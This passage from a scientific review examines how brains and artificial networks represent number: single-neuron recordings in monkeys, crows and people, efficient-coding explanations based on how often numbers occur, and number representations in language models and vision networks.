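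Number selectivity also depends on the brain region. In *Neurons in the Hippocampus of Crows Lack Responses to Non-spatial Abstract Categories*, Ditz, Kupferman and Nieder (2018) found hardly any number neurons in the hippocampus of crows that had many in the nidopallium.

### Single neurons in people

Doctors sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start, which allows researchers to record single neurons. In *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers*, Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues (2018) recorded 585 neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, while nine patients did simple sums. The numbers 1 to 5 appeared as dots or numerals.

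About 16% of the neurons were tuned to the number of dots and 3% to numerals, and only six neurons responded to both. The dot neurons fired gradually less as the number got further from their preferred one. The numeral neurons fired much less for every numeral other than their preferred one, and distance had little effect. Language models mostly receive numerals, so the numeral neurons may be the closer comparison, and they show little sign of a graded scale. But there were fewer than 20 of them, tested on only five numerals, which is too few to rule out a compressed scale for larger numbers.

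A later study, by Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues, in *Distinct neuronal representation of small and large numbers*, tested whether subitizing has its own mechanism. Seventeen patients saw zero to nine dots for half a second and judged whether the number was odd or even. Their errors and response times began to rise at just under four dots. Of 801 neurons, 121 were selective for number, and their tuning changed near the same point:

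- The curves of neurons preferring 0 to 3 were narrow and equally wide on a linear axis. From about 4 or 5, the width grew with the preferred number.
- Neurons preferring 0 to 3 fired below their resting rate for other numbers, which suggests that inhibition sharpens their tuning. Neurons preferring 4 to 9 did not.
- A classifier trained on the neurons' firing mostly confused small numbers with small ones and large numbers with large ones. The clearest boundary was between 4 and 5.

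A single logarithmic scale with constant tuning width cannot describe these neurons, because widths that are equal on a linear axis become narrower on a logarithmic axis as the number grows. The result fits the finding that people can say how many objects they see almost without error when there are four or fewer. Nieder and Merten found no such break in monkeys, whose neurons had tuning curves of the same width on a logarithmic axis for small and large numbers. The difference could come from the species, the brain region, or the monkeys' long training.

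### Maps in the human brain

Brain imaging covers much more of the brain than electrodes do, but it measures neuronal activity only indirectly. High-field scans reviewed by Lorenzi and colleagues show maps of number in the human parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain. The number that each patch responds to most changes gradually across the surface. *Population coding for visual and auditory quantity in human numerotopic maps* extends this research from sight to hearing.

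*Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges* found maps that include both small and large numbers. One continuous map could still produce the boundary near four if it contains neurons whose tuning sharpens for small numbers. In *Distinct Neural Signatures for Very Small and Very Large Numerosities*, Fornaciai and Park (2017) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 33 people who viewed either 1 to 4 or 100 to 400 dots. The responses differed between the two ranges about 100 milliseconds after the dots appeared, but by 160 to 180 milliseconds both ranges produced a similar response to number. Separate early processes may therefore feed a common later stage, which would also reconcile the boundary with the continuous maps.

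### Neurons that rise or fall steadily

Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found a different kind of code in the parietal cortex of two monkeys. They showed 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 dots in the part of the visual field each neuron responded to. The monkeys only had to look at a target on the opposite side of the screen, not judge the number. Of 57 neurons, 14 fired more as the number of dots increased and 17 fired less. Total area, dot size, density and the size of the expected reward did not explain the effect.

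In a tuned code, a number's position on the number line depends on *which* neurons are most active. The scale is compressed if the tuning curves of neighbouring numbers overlap more as the numbers grow. In a rising code, the position depends on *how much* the neurons fire, and the scale is compressed if each extra item adds less firing than the one before.

Roitman and colleagues could not tell whether their neurons encoded number on a linear or a logarithmic scale. In neurons that fired more as number increased, firing correlated slightly better with the number itself (0.86) than with its logarithm (0.82). In neurons that fired less, it correlated better with the logarithm (−0.82 against −0.73). A monkey's brain could therefore contain both a clearly compressed code, in neurons tuned to particular numbers, and a code closer to linear, in neurons whose firing rises with number.

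The two codes may be stages of one process. In some computer models, rising units add up the items and pass the total to tuned units, and Roitman and colleagues suggest that the parietal neurons do this for tuned neurons elsewhere. Nieder and Merten doubt it. If some of the neurons they recorded had been rising or falling ones, those that seemed to prefer 1 or 30 should have had unusually broad curves, but their curves were narrower than average. This is good evidence that the prefrontal neurons they recorded were tuned, though it doesn't rule out rising neurons at an earlier stage elsewhere in the brain.

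The task might also determine the code. Tom Verguts proposed that judging which of two quantities is larger favours rising neurons, while matching quantities favours tuned ones. The monkeys in Roitman and colleagues' experiment neither compared nor matched numbers, so finding rising neurons in them does not test this idea.

In *Visual adaptation reveals multichannel coding for numerosity*, participants who had adapted to 50 dots underestimated smaller arrays and overestimated larger ones. These opposite shifts suggest that people have many channels tuned to different numbers, because adaptation would weaken the channels near 50 most. If people instead had only two channels, one whose response rises with number and one whose response falls, adaptation would shift all estimates in the same direction.

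### From tuning to behaviour

The way researchers select neurons can make them look better tuned than they are. Any neuron fires most for *some* number, even if its firing is random, so grouping neurons by preferred number will always produce a peak. Nieder and Merten checked for this by finding each neuron's preferred number separately in two halves of the trials. The preferred numbers from the two halves agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.80 while the sample was visible. The same check is useful for tuned units in artificial networks.

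A peak at the edge of the tested range is harder to interpret. A neuron whose firing rises steadily with number would appear to prefer five if tested with one to five dots. Five was the most common preferred number in the first study of patients, so some of the neurons that appeared to prefer five may have been firing more as the number increased. The recordings also cover only a few regions of brains affected by epilepsy, because patients' medical needs determine where the electrodes go.

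The width of a neuron's tuning curve also doesn't by itself determine how precisely an animal can tell numbers apart. It shows how the neuron's average firing changes with number, not how much the firing varies from trial to trial. A brain can make finer distinctions than a typical neuron could support by combining many broadly tuned neurons or relying on the most sharply tuned ones. Nieder and Miller's tuning curves were 1.5 times as wide as the curves for the monkeys' choices, and Nieder and Merten's were 2.8 times as wide. In both studies the ratio was about the same for every number, which suggests that the neurons and the choices are related.

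Errors link the neurons' activity more closely to the monkeys' behavior. When the monkeys in Nieder and Merten's study chose wrongly, neurons fired about 30% less for their preferred number than on correct trials. In *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex*, monkeys had to make a given number of hand movements, and the activity of parietal neurons reflected whether they would make too many or too few. But a lapse of attention could both weaken the neurons' firing and cause the mistake. Establishing whether the weaker firing itself causes mistakes would require changing the neurons' activity, and these experiments only recorded it.

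## Why a compressed code might arise: limited capacity and the frequency of numbers

Recordings from monkeys, crows and people suggest that brains compress number, but they don't show why. One proposal is that a brain has limited capacity for representing number and gives most of it to small numbers, which it encounters most often. It applies *efficient coding*, a theory that Fred Attneave and Horace Barlow developed in the 1950s and 1960s, in which sensory systems convey as much information as their limits allow. If the proposal is right, a language model could acquire similar compression just from training on text in which small numbers are common.

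### Sharing out a limited scale

Suppose an internal scale has a fixed length and the same small amount of noise everywhere. Let p(n) be how often the number n occurs, and let μ(n) be its position on the scale. The most informative scale then follows in four steps.

1. The information that an internal value carries about the number equals the total variety of internal values (their *entropy*) minus the variety that comes from noise.
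2. The noise is the same everywhere, so the only way to gain information is to make the internal values more varied.
3. On a scale of fixed length, the values are most varied when every stretch of the scale is in use equally often.
4. Near n, each number takes up a length equal to the local slope, μ′(n), and occurs with frequency p(n). Use per unit of length is therefore p(n)/μ′(n), which is the same everywhere only if μ′(n) is proportional to p(n).

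If numbers occur with frequency 1/n, the slope is 1/n and the scale is ln(n). The ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000 then come up equally often, so each gets a third of the scale. More generally, if n occurs about n^(−α) as often as 1, where α is the *corpus exponent*, the scale is n^(1−α) and the compression exponent is

b = 1 − α.

If all numbers are equally common, α is 0 and the best scale is linear. An α of 0.5 gives a square-root scale. When α is above 1, b is negative, so the scale is more compressed than a logarithm and flattens out towards a ceiling.

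Ganguli and Simoncelli (2014), in *Efficient Sensory Encoding and Bayesian Inference with Heterogeneous Neural Populations*, derived the same rule for neurons tuned to different values. They fix the number of neurons and their average firing rate, and assume that neighbouring tuning curves overlap by the same amount everywhere, so the curves are narrower where neurons are more densely packed. The most informative arrangement packs neurons in proportion to how often each value occurs, so that each neuron covers an equal share of what the animal encounters. The smallest noticeable difference is then inversely proportional to that frequency. If the number n occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/n, the smallest noticeable difference grows in proportion to n, which is Weber's law.

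Nieder and Miller's results are hard to explain with this theory, because their monkeys' neurons encoded number on a compressed scale even though the numbers in training were about equally common. The theory fits this result only if the code reflects the numbers that monkeys, or their ancestors, encountered outside the laboratory.

### Other aims give other scales

Maximising information takes no account of the size of a mistake, although mistaking 10 for 30 usually matters more than mistaking it for 11. A brain might instead minimise the average size of its errors, or the average of their squares. With constant internal noise, the typical error near n is proportional to 1/μ′(n). Minimising the average of the errors raised to the power k, on a scale of fixed length, makes the slope proportional to p(n)^(1/(1+k)). The compression exponent becomes

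b = 1 − α/(1+k),

and letting k shrink to zero recovers the rule for maximum information. The table shows b for three corpus exponents. Researchers have found values close to 0.773 and 2 in text, while 1 is the value for which maximum information gives a logarithm.

| Aim | α = 0.773 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most information | 0.23 | 0 (logarithmic) | −1 |
| Smallest average error (k = 1) | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0 (logarithmic) |
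| Smallest average squared error (k = 2) | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Ganguli and Simoncelli also found that the best code depends on what it is meant to optimise. When their population minimises the average squared threshold, the density of neurons is proportional to the square root of frequency. Thresholds then depend on frequency even more weakly than in the bottom row of the table, because the population can also redistribute its firing. If frequency falls as 1/n, thresholds grow only as n^0.25.

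Two quite different combinations of aim and frequency therefore lead to a logarithm. If researchers can choose both after seeing the data, they can explain almost any degree of compression. They can test the theory properly only if they fix the aim in advance and measure the frequencies separately.

### Tests on people

Steven Piantadosi (2016) used each number's frequency in language, which falls roughly as 1/n², to estimate how often people need to represent it. Without assuming Weber's law, he showed that a logarithmic scale minimises the expected error for those frequencies. This is a good argument that the scale suits the frequencies, but it may have arisen for another reason.

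Samuel Cheyette and Piantadosi (2020) added a limit on information to explain why people judge numbers almost exactly up to about four. In their model, an observer expects small numbers, and looking at a display can shift this expectation by only a limited number of bits. Identifying a small number takes few bits because the observer already partly expected it. Larger numbers are less expected and would take more bits than the limit allows, so the observer's estimates have a spread roughly proportional to the number. A boundary near four, in behaviour or in neurons, would then not require two separate systems.

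The model predicts that people who see less of a display will be exact over a smaller range and underestimate more. Cheyette and Piantadosi tested this in four online experiments, each with 100 participants, who saw between 1 and 15 dots. Some varied the viewing time from 40 to 640 milliseconds, and one varied the contrast. At the shortest times, participants made mistakes even on small sets, and their underestimation faded as viewing time increased. In the first experiment, the fitted limit averaged 4.2 bits, which corresponds to exact answers up to about four and a coefficient of variation of 0.17 above that. Their model fitted much better than one with a constant Weber fraction. But their model behaves similarly with frequencies other than 1/n², so these results support the limit on information more than any particular role for frequency.

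Arthur Prat-Carrabin and Michael Woodford (2022) varied how often different numbers appeared. Participants saw ten numerals between 10.00 and 99.99, alternately red and green, for half a second each, and chose the colour with the higher average. Depending on the block, all values were equally likely, small values were more common, or large values were more common. Participants' choices implied that they encoded the rarer numbers less precisely. When large numbers were common, precision improved with size over most of the range, the reverse of Weber's law. The best-fitting aim had k = 0.7, which lies between maximizing information and minimizing average error.

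This is the strongest evidence that frequency affects how precisely people encode number, because the experimenters controlled how often each number appeared. The experiment also used numerals, which are closer than dots to a language model's input. But the fit was imperfect. When all values were equally likely, participants should have been equally precise throughout, but they were most precise at around 40. If people can adapt within a session, it is also harder to explain why monkeys kept a compressed code after long training with equally common numbers.

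The capacity limit may not be fixed. If people spread a fixed capacity over the numbers they expect, doubling the range should double their imprecision. In *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, Prat-Carrabin and Woodford (2026) found that imprecision grew more slowly than the range, and at different rates in a dot-estimation task and a comparison task. They argue that people weigh the reward for precision against the mental resources it requires, and so devote more resources when the range is wide.

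### How often numbers occur in text

Dehaene and Jacques Mehler (1992) found that number words become less frequent as the numbers get larger, with peaks at round numbers, and that this pattern is similar across languages. Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, repeated the count for the numbers 1 to 99 in books in six languages. They corrected for compounds, so that "twenty-two" did not also count as "twenty" and "two". In English, the corpus exponent was 2.05, and the size of a number explained 82% of the variation in its log frequency. The other languages had nearly the same profile, as did numerals written in digits.

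A smooth curve misses some of the variation in how often numbers are used. Besides the peaks at multiples of five and ten, Pajot and colleagues found that 24 is more common than 26, and 36 more common than 34, even though each pair uses the same component words. They suggest that people use a number more often when it is a simple product of smaller ones. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that round numbers, common dates and small integers dominate training text. If frequency determined spacing at this level of detail, a model should leave more space around 100 than around 97.

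The frequencies may themselves be a product of human psychology. Dehaene and Mehler concluded that the way people represent number, including Weber's law, influences how often they use each number word. Pajot and colleagues object that treating 1/n² as a fact about which numbers people need assumes the pattern that a theory should explain. Explaining the human scale by the frequency of number words is therefore partly circular. This circularity doesn't arise for a language model, because its training text exists before the model does, but the model might then acquire a compressed scale from writers who already have one.

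Luca Rinaldi and Marco Marelli (2020) reported that the use of number words in natural language follows Weber's law. A model might also learn compressed spacing from the contexts in which numbers appear, regardless of how frequent each number is.

Cacioli counted about six million mentions of the integers 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 documents from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The corpus exponent was 0.773, far lower than in books. According to the fitted curves, 1 is about 20 times as common as 50 on the web and about 3,000 times as common in English books. Some of the difference could come from the wider range of numbers, and some from the dates, prices and scores common on web pages, but nobody has separated these causes.

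### The predicted exponent and the measured one

Cacioli presents the count as confirming the condition for efficient coding, since the corpus exponent of 0.773 is fairly close to 1. The formula can also be used for a stricter check, because the compression exponent it gives for this corpus is 1 − 0.773, or about 0.23. In the same paper, Cacioli estimated an exponent of about 0.01 from distances between hidden states in models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

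Both values mean strong compression, but the scales differ noticeably. With an exponent of 0.23, the distance from 100 to 1,000 should be 2.8 times the distance from 1 to 10. With 0.01, the two distances are within 5% of each other. The models therefore compress numbers considerably more than the count predicts.

Cacioli argues that Ganguli and Simoncelli's framework gives approximately logarithmic compression for any corpus exponent between 0.5 and 1.5. But under the framework's formula, this range runs from a square-root scale to one compressed well beyond a logarithm, so "approximately logarithmic" is a loose description.

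The paper also offers two explanations for the extra compression. Networks don't have a brain's metabolic constraints, and they must fit numbers into a space that also holds everything else they have learned. Neither explanation follows from the theory, because in Ganguli and Simoncelli's solution the number of neurons and the total firing rate only rescale the result. A tighter capacity limit would make a network less precise for every number, but it would not move the exponent from 0.23 to 0.01.

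A simpler possibility is that number frequencies in OpenWebText, a stand-in for the models' training data, differ from those in the actual data. A corpus exponent of 0.99 would remove the gap, and books and web pages differ enough that the right mixture of text could plausibly have that exponent. If the corpus exponent of 0.773 is correct, assuming that the code minimises errors rather than maximises information would not remove the gap, because it predicts weaker compression. But if number frequencies in the training text were closer to 1/n², minimising the average error would predict a logarithm.

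The assumption of constant noise is doubtful too. In *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, Cacioli found that a number's hidden states varied more across sentences when the number was more frequent, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85. Along the main number axis, this scatter shrank as numbers grew, with exponents between −0.17 and −0.42. If the scatter is noise that depends on position along the scale, an efficient network should place numbers closer together where the noise is lower. The best slope is then proportional to frequency times noise, and the predicted compression exponent falls from 0.23 to between 0.06 and −0.19.

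That range includes the measured 0.01, but it is wide enough that the agreement could easily be a coincidence. And if the noise is in the numbers themselves rather than in their positions, the most informative spacing doesn't change.

Finally, maximising information about number may be the wrong description of what these models learn. They learn to predict the next piece of text, and no part of that training requires them to divide up a number scale efficiently. Cacioli tested whether frequency alone creates the pattern, using 26 nouns chosen to match the numbers' frequencies. Distances between the nouns' hidden states correlated much more strongly with their meanings (0.41 to 0.66) than with their frequency ranks (0.04 to 0.17). So frequency could at most set the spacing along an axis the model has already learned from context.

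### Comparing models trained on different text

Studying models whose training data is public can reduce the uncertainty about that data. In *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues counted the integers from 0 to 10,000 in four documented training corpora and fitted a corpus exponent to each. They then reduced the hidden states for numbers in each of nine models trained on these corpora to positions on a single line, and estimated how compressed the line was.

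Models trained on text with flatter number frequencies had less compressed number lines. Efficient coding predicts this direction, because a code should give large numbers more room when they appear relatively more often. Models with less compressed lines also compared numbers more accurately, judging by which answer they assigned the higher probability, so a more human-like scale may be a handicap for a network. That would make sense if internal noise limits comparisons, because weaker compression leaves more space between large numbers.

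However, nine models trained on four corpora provide only four independent data points on number frequency. Even a perfect match to the predicted order of the corpora would occur by chance one time in 24. The corpora must also differ in other ways, such as how much mathematics or code they contain, and the models may differ in size or in how they split numbers into tokens.

The link with accuracy has another weakness. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* cites evidence that accuracy in arithmetic depends more on how often the particular numbers occur in training text than on model size. A corpus in which numbers occur with more even frequency gives a model more practice with large numbers. That practice could both improve the model's comparisons and make its scale less compressed, without the scale affecting the comparisons.

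A proper test would train otherwise identical models on text with controlled number frequencies. If the models encode numbers to maximize information, corpus exponents of 0, 0.5 and 1 should produce compression exponents of about 1, 0.5 and 0. The most informative version would make large numbers more common than small ones, which should stretch out the upper end of the scale. If a model still compressed large numbers, that would be strong evidence against the frequency explanation.

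The experimenters would have to change how often numbers appear without changing their contexts. Replacing "three children" with "700 children" changes how common each number is, but it also changes what the text implies about the number's size. Giving more weight to existing documents that contain large numbers would keep most contexts natural but would change the mix of topics.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) shows that altering the numbers in training text is feasible. It describes models trained on several altered versions of 10 billion tokens of web text. One version swapped in the sequence of numbers from another passage, which broke the link between numbers and the surrounding words. Another replaced every number with a random one, drawn according to how often each occurs. These experiments examined repeating patterns in the models' number codes, not compression, but the same versions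 could help separate the effects of frequency and context. If compressed spacing survived random replacement, frequency would be enough to produce it. Even then, the model might only be ordering tokens from common to rare, because such text would contain no information about which numbers are larger.

### Networks with a built-in logarithmic scale

Designers can also give a network a logarithmic scale directly. In *Representing Latent Dimensions Using Compressed Number Lines*, Maini, Mochizuki-Freeman and colleagues built a network that begins with a timeline. When an event occurs, 64 units activate, then fade at different rates. Fixed connections combine them into 50 more units, each responding most strongly at a particular delay after the event. The designers spaced these delays logarithmically, from 5 to 20,000 time steps, and each unit's response widens in proportion to its preferred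 delay.

A learned signal controls how fast the first units fade. If they fade only when a certain object appears, the later units respond to the number of appearances instead of the time that has passed. The network has to learn which inputs should control the fading, but the logarithmic spacing is fixed from the start.

In one test, the compressed network had to learn from three examples that a second event follows the first after 50, 500 or 5,000 steps. Its timing errors grew roughly in proportion to the delay, much as Weber's law suggests. One of the five other networks was perfect at the two shorter delays, but all five failed at 5,000 steps, where the compressed network still gave useful predictions. The compressed network's proportional errors result from its design, so they are not evidence that ordinary training would produce a logarithmic scale. But the test does show a benefit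 of such a scale, since the same 50 units can cover delays of very different lengths with similar relative precision.

The design imitates *time cells*, neurons that fire one after another during a delay. In *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed*, Cao, Bladon and colleagues (2022) analysed 131 of these cells in four rats that had to remember an object for eight seconds. The cells' preferred times were evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, and their responses widened in proportion to the delay. Cao and colleagues derive this arrangement from the need to cover the whole timeline with similar relative resolution, not from how often events occur at each delay.

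The same reasoning could apply to language models. Text refers to quantities as different as a few children and hundreds of dollars, and a difference of 5 matters much more when the quantity is small. If predicting text mostly requires a model to track relative differences, its scale could be almost logarithmic even with a corpus exponent of 0.77.

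## Simulated number sense in vision networks

According to the frequency explanation, a number scale adapts to the numbers a system encounters. Researchers can test this in artificial vision networks because they control every image a network is trained on and can also study untrained networks.

### From built-in to learned detectors

Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux (1993) built one of the first network models of number perception. According to *The Challenge of Modeling the Acquisition of Mathematical Concepts*, they wired the ability in by hand because they assumed it was present at birth. Their model corrected for object size and added up the objects in *summation units*, whose activity rose with number. These units fed detectors tuned to particular numbers.

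Verguts and Fias (2004) let a network learn its number detectors. They also made the problem easier by having each object switch on one input unit regardless of its size, so the network did not have to learn to ignore size.

*An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* (Zorzi and Testolin, 2018) describes a 2010 simulation that used evolution instead of learning. Two hundred agents, each controlled by a small network, searched a grid whose cells held up to nine pieces of food. The program repeatedly picked two agents and replaced the worse forager with a slightly mutated mixture of both. After several million rounds, many agents could choose the larger of two amounts, although about a fifth still chose at random. Agents made more mistakes when the amounts were large or close together. The activity of their internal units rose or fell steadily with number, like that of the parietal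 neurons that Roitman and colleagues recorded. But here too, each piece of food switched on one input unit.

### Learning to reconstruct images

Ivilin Stoianov and Marco Zorzi (2012) trained a network on the pictures themselves. Lorenzi and colleagues report that it was trained only to reconstruct 51,200 black-and-white images with up to 32 objects each. Some of its units came to respond to size and others to number, and the responses of the number units rose or fell steadily as the number of objects increased. *Probabilistic Models and Generative Neural Networks* reports that the researchers then trained a simple linear read-out to compare numbers using the network's internal responses. The read-out's comparisons followed Weber's law and were about as precise as those of adults.

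Zorzi and Testolin explain that units in the first layer act as small filters, each responding to contrast at one place in the picture. A number unit adds up many of these responses. Large objects activate more filters than small ones, so the total depends on area as well as number. The number unit corrects for this using a separate signal for total area.

If this correction is imperfect, the network's comparisons will depend on the ratio between the numbers. Suppose each object counts for up to 15% too much or too little, depending on how large the objects in that picture are. Ten objects then register as 8.5 to 11.5, and a hundred as 85 to 115. The error grows in proportion to the number, as in Weber's law, even though the scale is linear. If the errors were independent for each object, the total error would grow more slowly, as √n, as it does when people count aloud.

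In their own simulations, Zorzi and Testolin set the first layer's filters by hand and gave the second layer random connections. Before the second layer had learned anything, a read-out trained on the network had a Weber fraction of about 0.35. The fraction fell to 0.20 as the second layer learned from images. The random network could still make the easier comparisons when the read-out had trained on only 184 pairs of images.

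But much of this early ability came from cues other than number. When one set had twice as many objects as the other, the random network scored 99% if the set with more objects also had bigger objects, more total area and longer outlines, but only 65% if these cues favored the other set. After learning, the scores were 97% and 96%, so experience with pictures mainly helped the network separate number from size.

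In *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2019) gave 40 people and 144 networks of this kind the same dot comparisons. They varied number, size and spacing independently and estimated how much each affected the choices. People averaged 83% correct and relied mainly on number, but size or spacing measurably biased all but five of them. After one pass through the training images, the networks relied more on the total perimeter of the dots than on their number. After 200 passes they relied mainly on number, even more than people did, and their Weber fraction had fallen from 0.32 to 0.22. Children's judgements change in the same direction between age four and adulthood.

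These results support the networks as models of how people separate number from other cues. They don't show the shape of the networks' number scale, because the analysis predicts choices from the logarithm of each ratio and so assumes that choices depend on ratios.

### Networks trained to recognise objects

Stoianov and Zorzi trained their network only on sets of objects, which may have biased it towards number. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) used a task unrelated to number. They trained a *convolutional network*, which applies the same small filters across an image, to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories, such as wolf spiders and necklaces. It classified 49.9% of new photographs correctly.

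Nasr and colleagues then removed the classifying stage and showed the rest of the network 336 pictures of 1 to 30 dots, seven for each of 16 numbers in each of three display types. The first type had dots of about the same size, the second had constant total area and density, and the third had mixed shapes within an outline of constant size. They counted a unit as selective if an analysis of variance showed an effect of number but no effect of display type and no interaction between the two.

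Of 37,632 units in the final layer, 3,601 (9.6%) passed the test for number selectivity. Each responded most to one number of dots and less to numbers further away. That number was one or two for more than half of these units, and 22 for only 19 of them. On a linear axis, the tuning curves were lopsided and were wider for units tuned to larger numbers. Bell curves fitted them better on square-root, cube-root and logarithmic axes, but the fits on these three axes did not differ significantly. The fits therefore do not establish Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that a logarithmic number line describes the units best. Nieder and Merten's earlier recordings from monkeys, which covered the same range of numbers, also left it unclear which of the three scales fits best.

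Nasr and colleagues also trained a small second network to judge whether two pictures had the same number of dots, using the responses of the selective units. It was right 81% of the time, where chance was 50%, and made more mistakes when the numbers were large or close together. Its errors fitted a compressed scale better than a linear one. But in the training pairs that didn't match, the second number was always about 30% or 60% above or below the first. The network never had to learn fine distinctions between large numbers, and this alone could have made its errors spread in proportion to number.

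### Networks with no training

In *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), Gwangsu Kim and colleagues found number-tuned units in networks that had not been trained. The group's abstract in the proceedings of the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020) describes how they randomly shuffled the connection weights of AlexNet, an image classifier, and showed it pictures of 1 to 30 dots. According to KAIST, the South Korean university where they worked, the tuning arises when units combine signals from earlier units whose responses rise or fall with number.

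Adding two inputs can tune a unit to a particular number only if at least one input is curved, because two straight lines add up to another straight line, which has no peak in the middle. Suppose one input raises the unit's activity by 2√(kn), where n is the number of dots and k is a constant, and the other lowers it by n. The total is highest at n = k and returns to zero at n = 4k. With k = 4 the unit responds most to four dots and stops responding at 16, and with k = 8 it responds most to eight and stops at 32. The curves widen in proportion to the number at their peak, so their width is constant on a logarithmic axis, although neither input is logarithmic. If tuned units arise in this way, their compression comes from the curve in the earlier responses, so that curve is what needs explaining.

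Nasr and colleagues had argued that number-tuned units don't need inputs from units whose responses rise or fall steadily with number. Only 0.5% of the units in their network's final layer responded this way, and silencing the steady units in the last three layers left the tuning largely unchanged. But they counted a unit as steady only if it passed their test for number selectivity and its response curve was reasonably close to a straight line. A unit that responds to both number and dot size would fail the selectivity test, yet later units could still combine many such responses into a tuned one, so Kim and colleagues' explanation remains plausible.

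Training seems to make the units more reliable. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder (2021) showed a network zero to four dots before and after it learned to recognise objects. The share of units selective for number fell from 16.9% before training to 10.5% afterwards. However, the selective units in the untrained network mostly preferred numbers at the ends of the range, as units with steadily rising or falling responses would. Their average responses also had a much larger standard error, 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.043 after training. In the trained network, bell curves explained 90% of the variation in tuning on a logarithmic axis and 84% on a linear one. This difference is modest, and a test of only five numbers gives little evidence about the exact scale.

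### Whether the number units survive a larger test

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, reject the claim that object recognition produces number detectors. They repeated the analysis by Nasr and colleagues with between 5 and 100 pictures for each combination of number and display type, and the share of selective units fell sharply as they added pictures. In the original test, a network with random weights had more selective units than the trained one, and the tuning curves of untrained networks resembled those of monkey neurons just as closely.

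Zhang and Wu then trained the same type of network to name the number of dots, using 600 pictures of each number. The table compares the results, along with those of Nasr and Nieder.

| Network | Pictures per combination | Selective units |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on objects | 7 | 9.6% |
| Trained on objects | 20 | about 2% |
| Trained on objects | 80 | none |
| Untrained | 7 | 12.8% |
| Trained on number, familiar dot sizes | 100 | about 60% |
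| Trained on number, more varied dot sizes | 100 | none |
| Trained on objects, 0 to 4 dots (Nasr and Nieder) | 40, if evenly divided | 10.5% |

Zhang and Wu attribute the original result to testing so many units with so few pictures. That can't be the whole explanation, because chance alone would make only about 1% of units pass the test for number. The selection rule also requires that the analysis find no effect of display type, and this requirement probably matters more. With few pictures, the analysis can easily miss a real effect, so a unit that is slightly sensitive to dot size or density may qualify when a larger set of pictures would have excluded it.

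On this reading, most of the units respond to number, but they also respond to other properties of the picture. The objection then defeats the claim that they encode number abstractly, but the network may still contain usable information about number. For example, when Zhang and Wu increased the variation in dot size by 50% for their own number-trained network, no units counted as selective in the large test, yet the network still chose the correct number from 16 options 64.2% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. The share of selective units is therefore a poor measure of what a network can distinguish. Researchers who record from animals use a similar rule to identify selective neurons, with a limited number of trials, so some of those neurons might also fail a larger test.

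If untrained networks with random weights produce monkey-like curves, finding such curves in a trained network isn't evidence that training created them. It is also weak evidence that the network and the brain process number in the same way.

Some results for small numbers hold up better. Zhang and Wu found that units preferring one, two or four dots kept clear peaks in larger tests, even in the network trained on objects. Nasr and Nieder's result also suggests this, since they used only small numbers and more pictures than the original study. However, they included blank images, which are easy to tell apart from any picture with dots.

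Zhang and Wu also suggest that their number-trained network has something like subitizing, because it stayed accurate for up to four dots when dot sizes varied more and became less certain from six upwards. Ordinary estimation would produce the same pattern. The network's only possible outputs were 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 30, so the nearest wrong answers to 4 were 2 and 6. An observer with a Weber fraction of 0.09 who picks the closest of these options would be right more than 99% of the time for four dots and about 63% of the time overall, which is almost exactly the network's average accuracy.

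### Number in photographs

Information about number could also be spread across many units, none of which is a number detector. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks*, examined the 1,000 units that AlexNet uses to name categories. They showed the trained network photographs in which people had labelled between one and seven objects. With more objects, the units were more active on average and their activity varied less from one photograph to another. An untrained AlexNet tested on mosaics of several pictures did not show this pattern.

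Wu and colleagues selected 61 units whose activity rose or fell consistently with number, and trained a small network to estimate the number of objects from them. On new photographs that differed by three objects, the network picked the one with more objects 72% of the time. Accuracy fell to 66% when the researchers blacked out the background. When they also replaced the objects with patches of noise, the network could no longer tell which photograph had more, so it was not simply counting regions that stood out. Both the network and 12 human participants compared photographs more accurately when AlexNet's categories matched the objects well.

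This group code avoids the problem of defining a number unit, but photographs are harder to control than dots. A scene with seven labelled objects probably has more detail and smaller objects than a scene with one. Wu and colleagues note that the network overestimated one or two objects and underestimated six or seven, as people do. Any uncertain estimator that has learned the range of one to seven would tend to do this. Wu and colleagues analysed accuracy by the difference between two numbers rather than their ratio, so the experiment provides little evidence about compression.

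### Changes during training

Wang and Varma (2026), in *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts*, followed ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, through 90 passes of training on photographs. After each pass, they showed it pictures of one to nine items and measured how similar its internal responses were for each pair of numbers. They assumed that more similar responses would correspond to slower human comparisons. Their six sets of pictures ranged from black circles with equal total area to clip art found online.

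The distance effect appeared early and grew stronger in most sets. The ratio effect followed the same pattern, except in the most varied sets. The size effect stayed weak, especially for the plain circles.

The size effect is the most informative about compression, because any ordered scale produces a distance effect. Even a strong ratio effect is weak evidence of compression when only the numbers one to nine are used. If those numbers were evenly spaced, the logarithm of the ratio between two numbers would still explain 73% of the variation in the distance between them.

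Wang and Varma's benchmark for human-like number representation, a correlation near 1 between similarity and average size, is too strict. If similarity falls linearly with distance, a perfectly logarithmic scale gives a correlation of 0.42, and an evenly spaced scale gives 0. A weak positive correlation is therefore compatible with anything from slight to strong compression.

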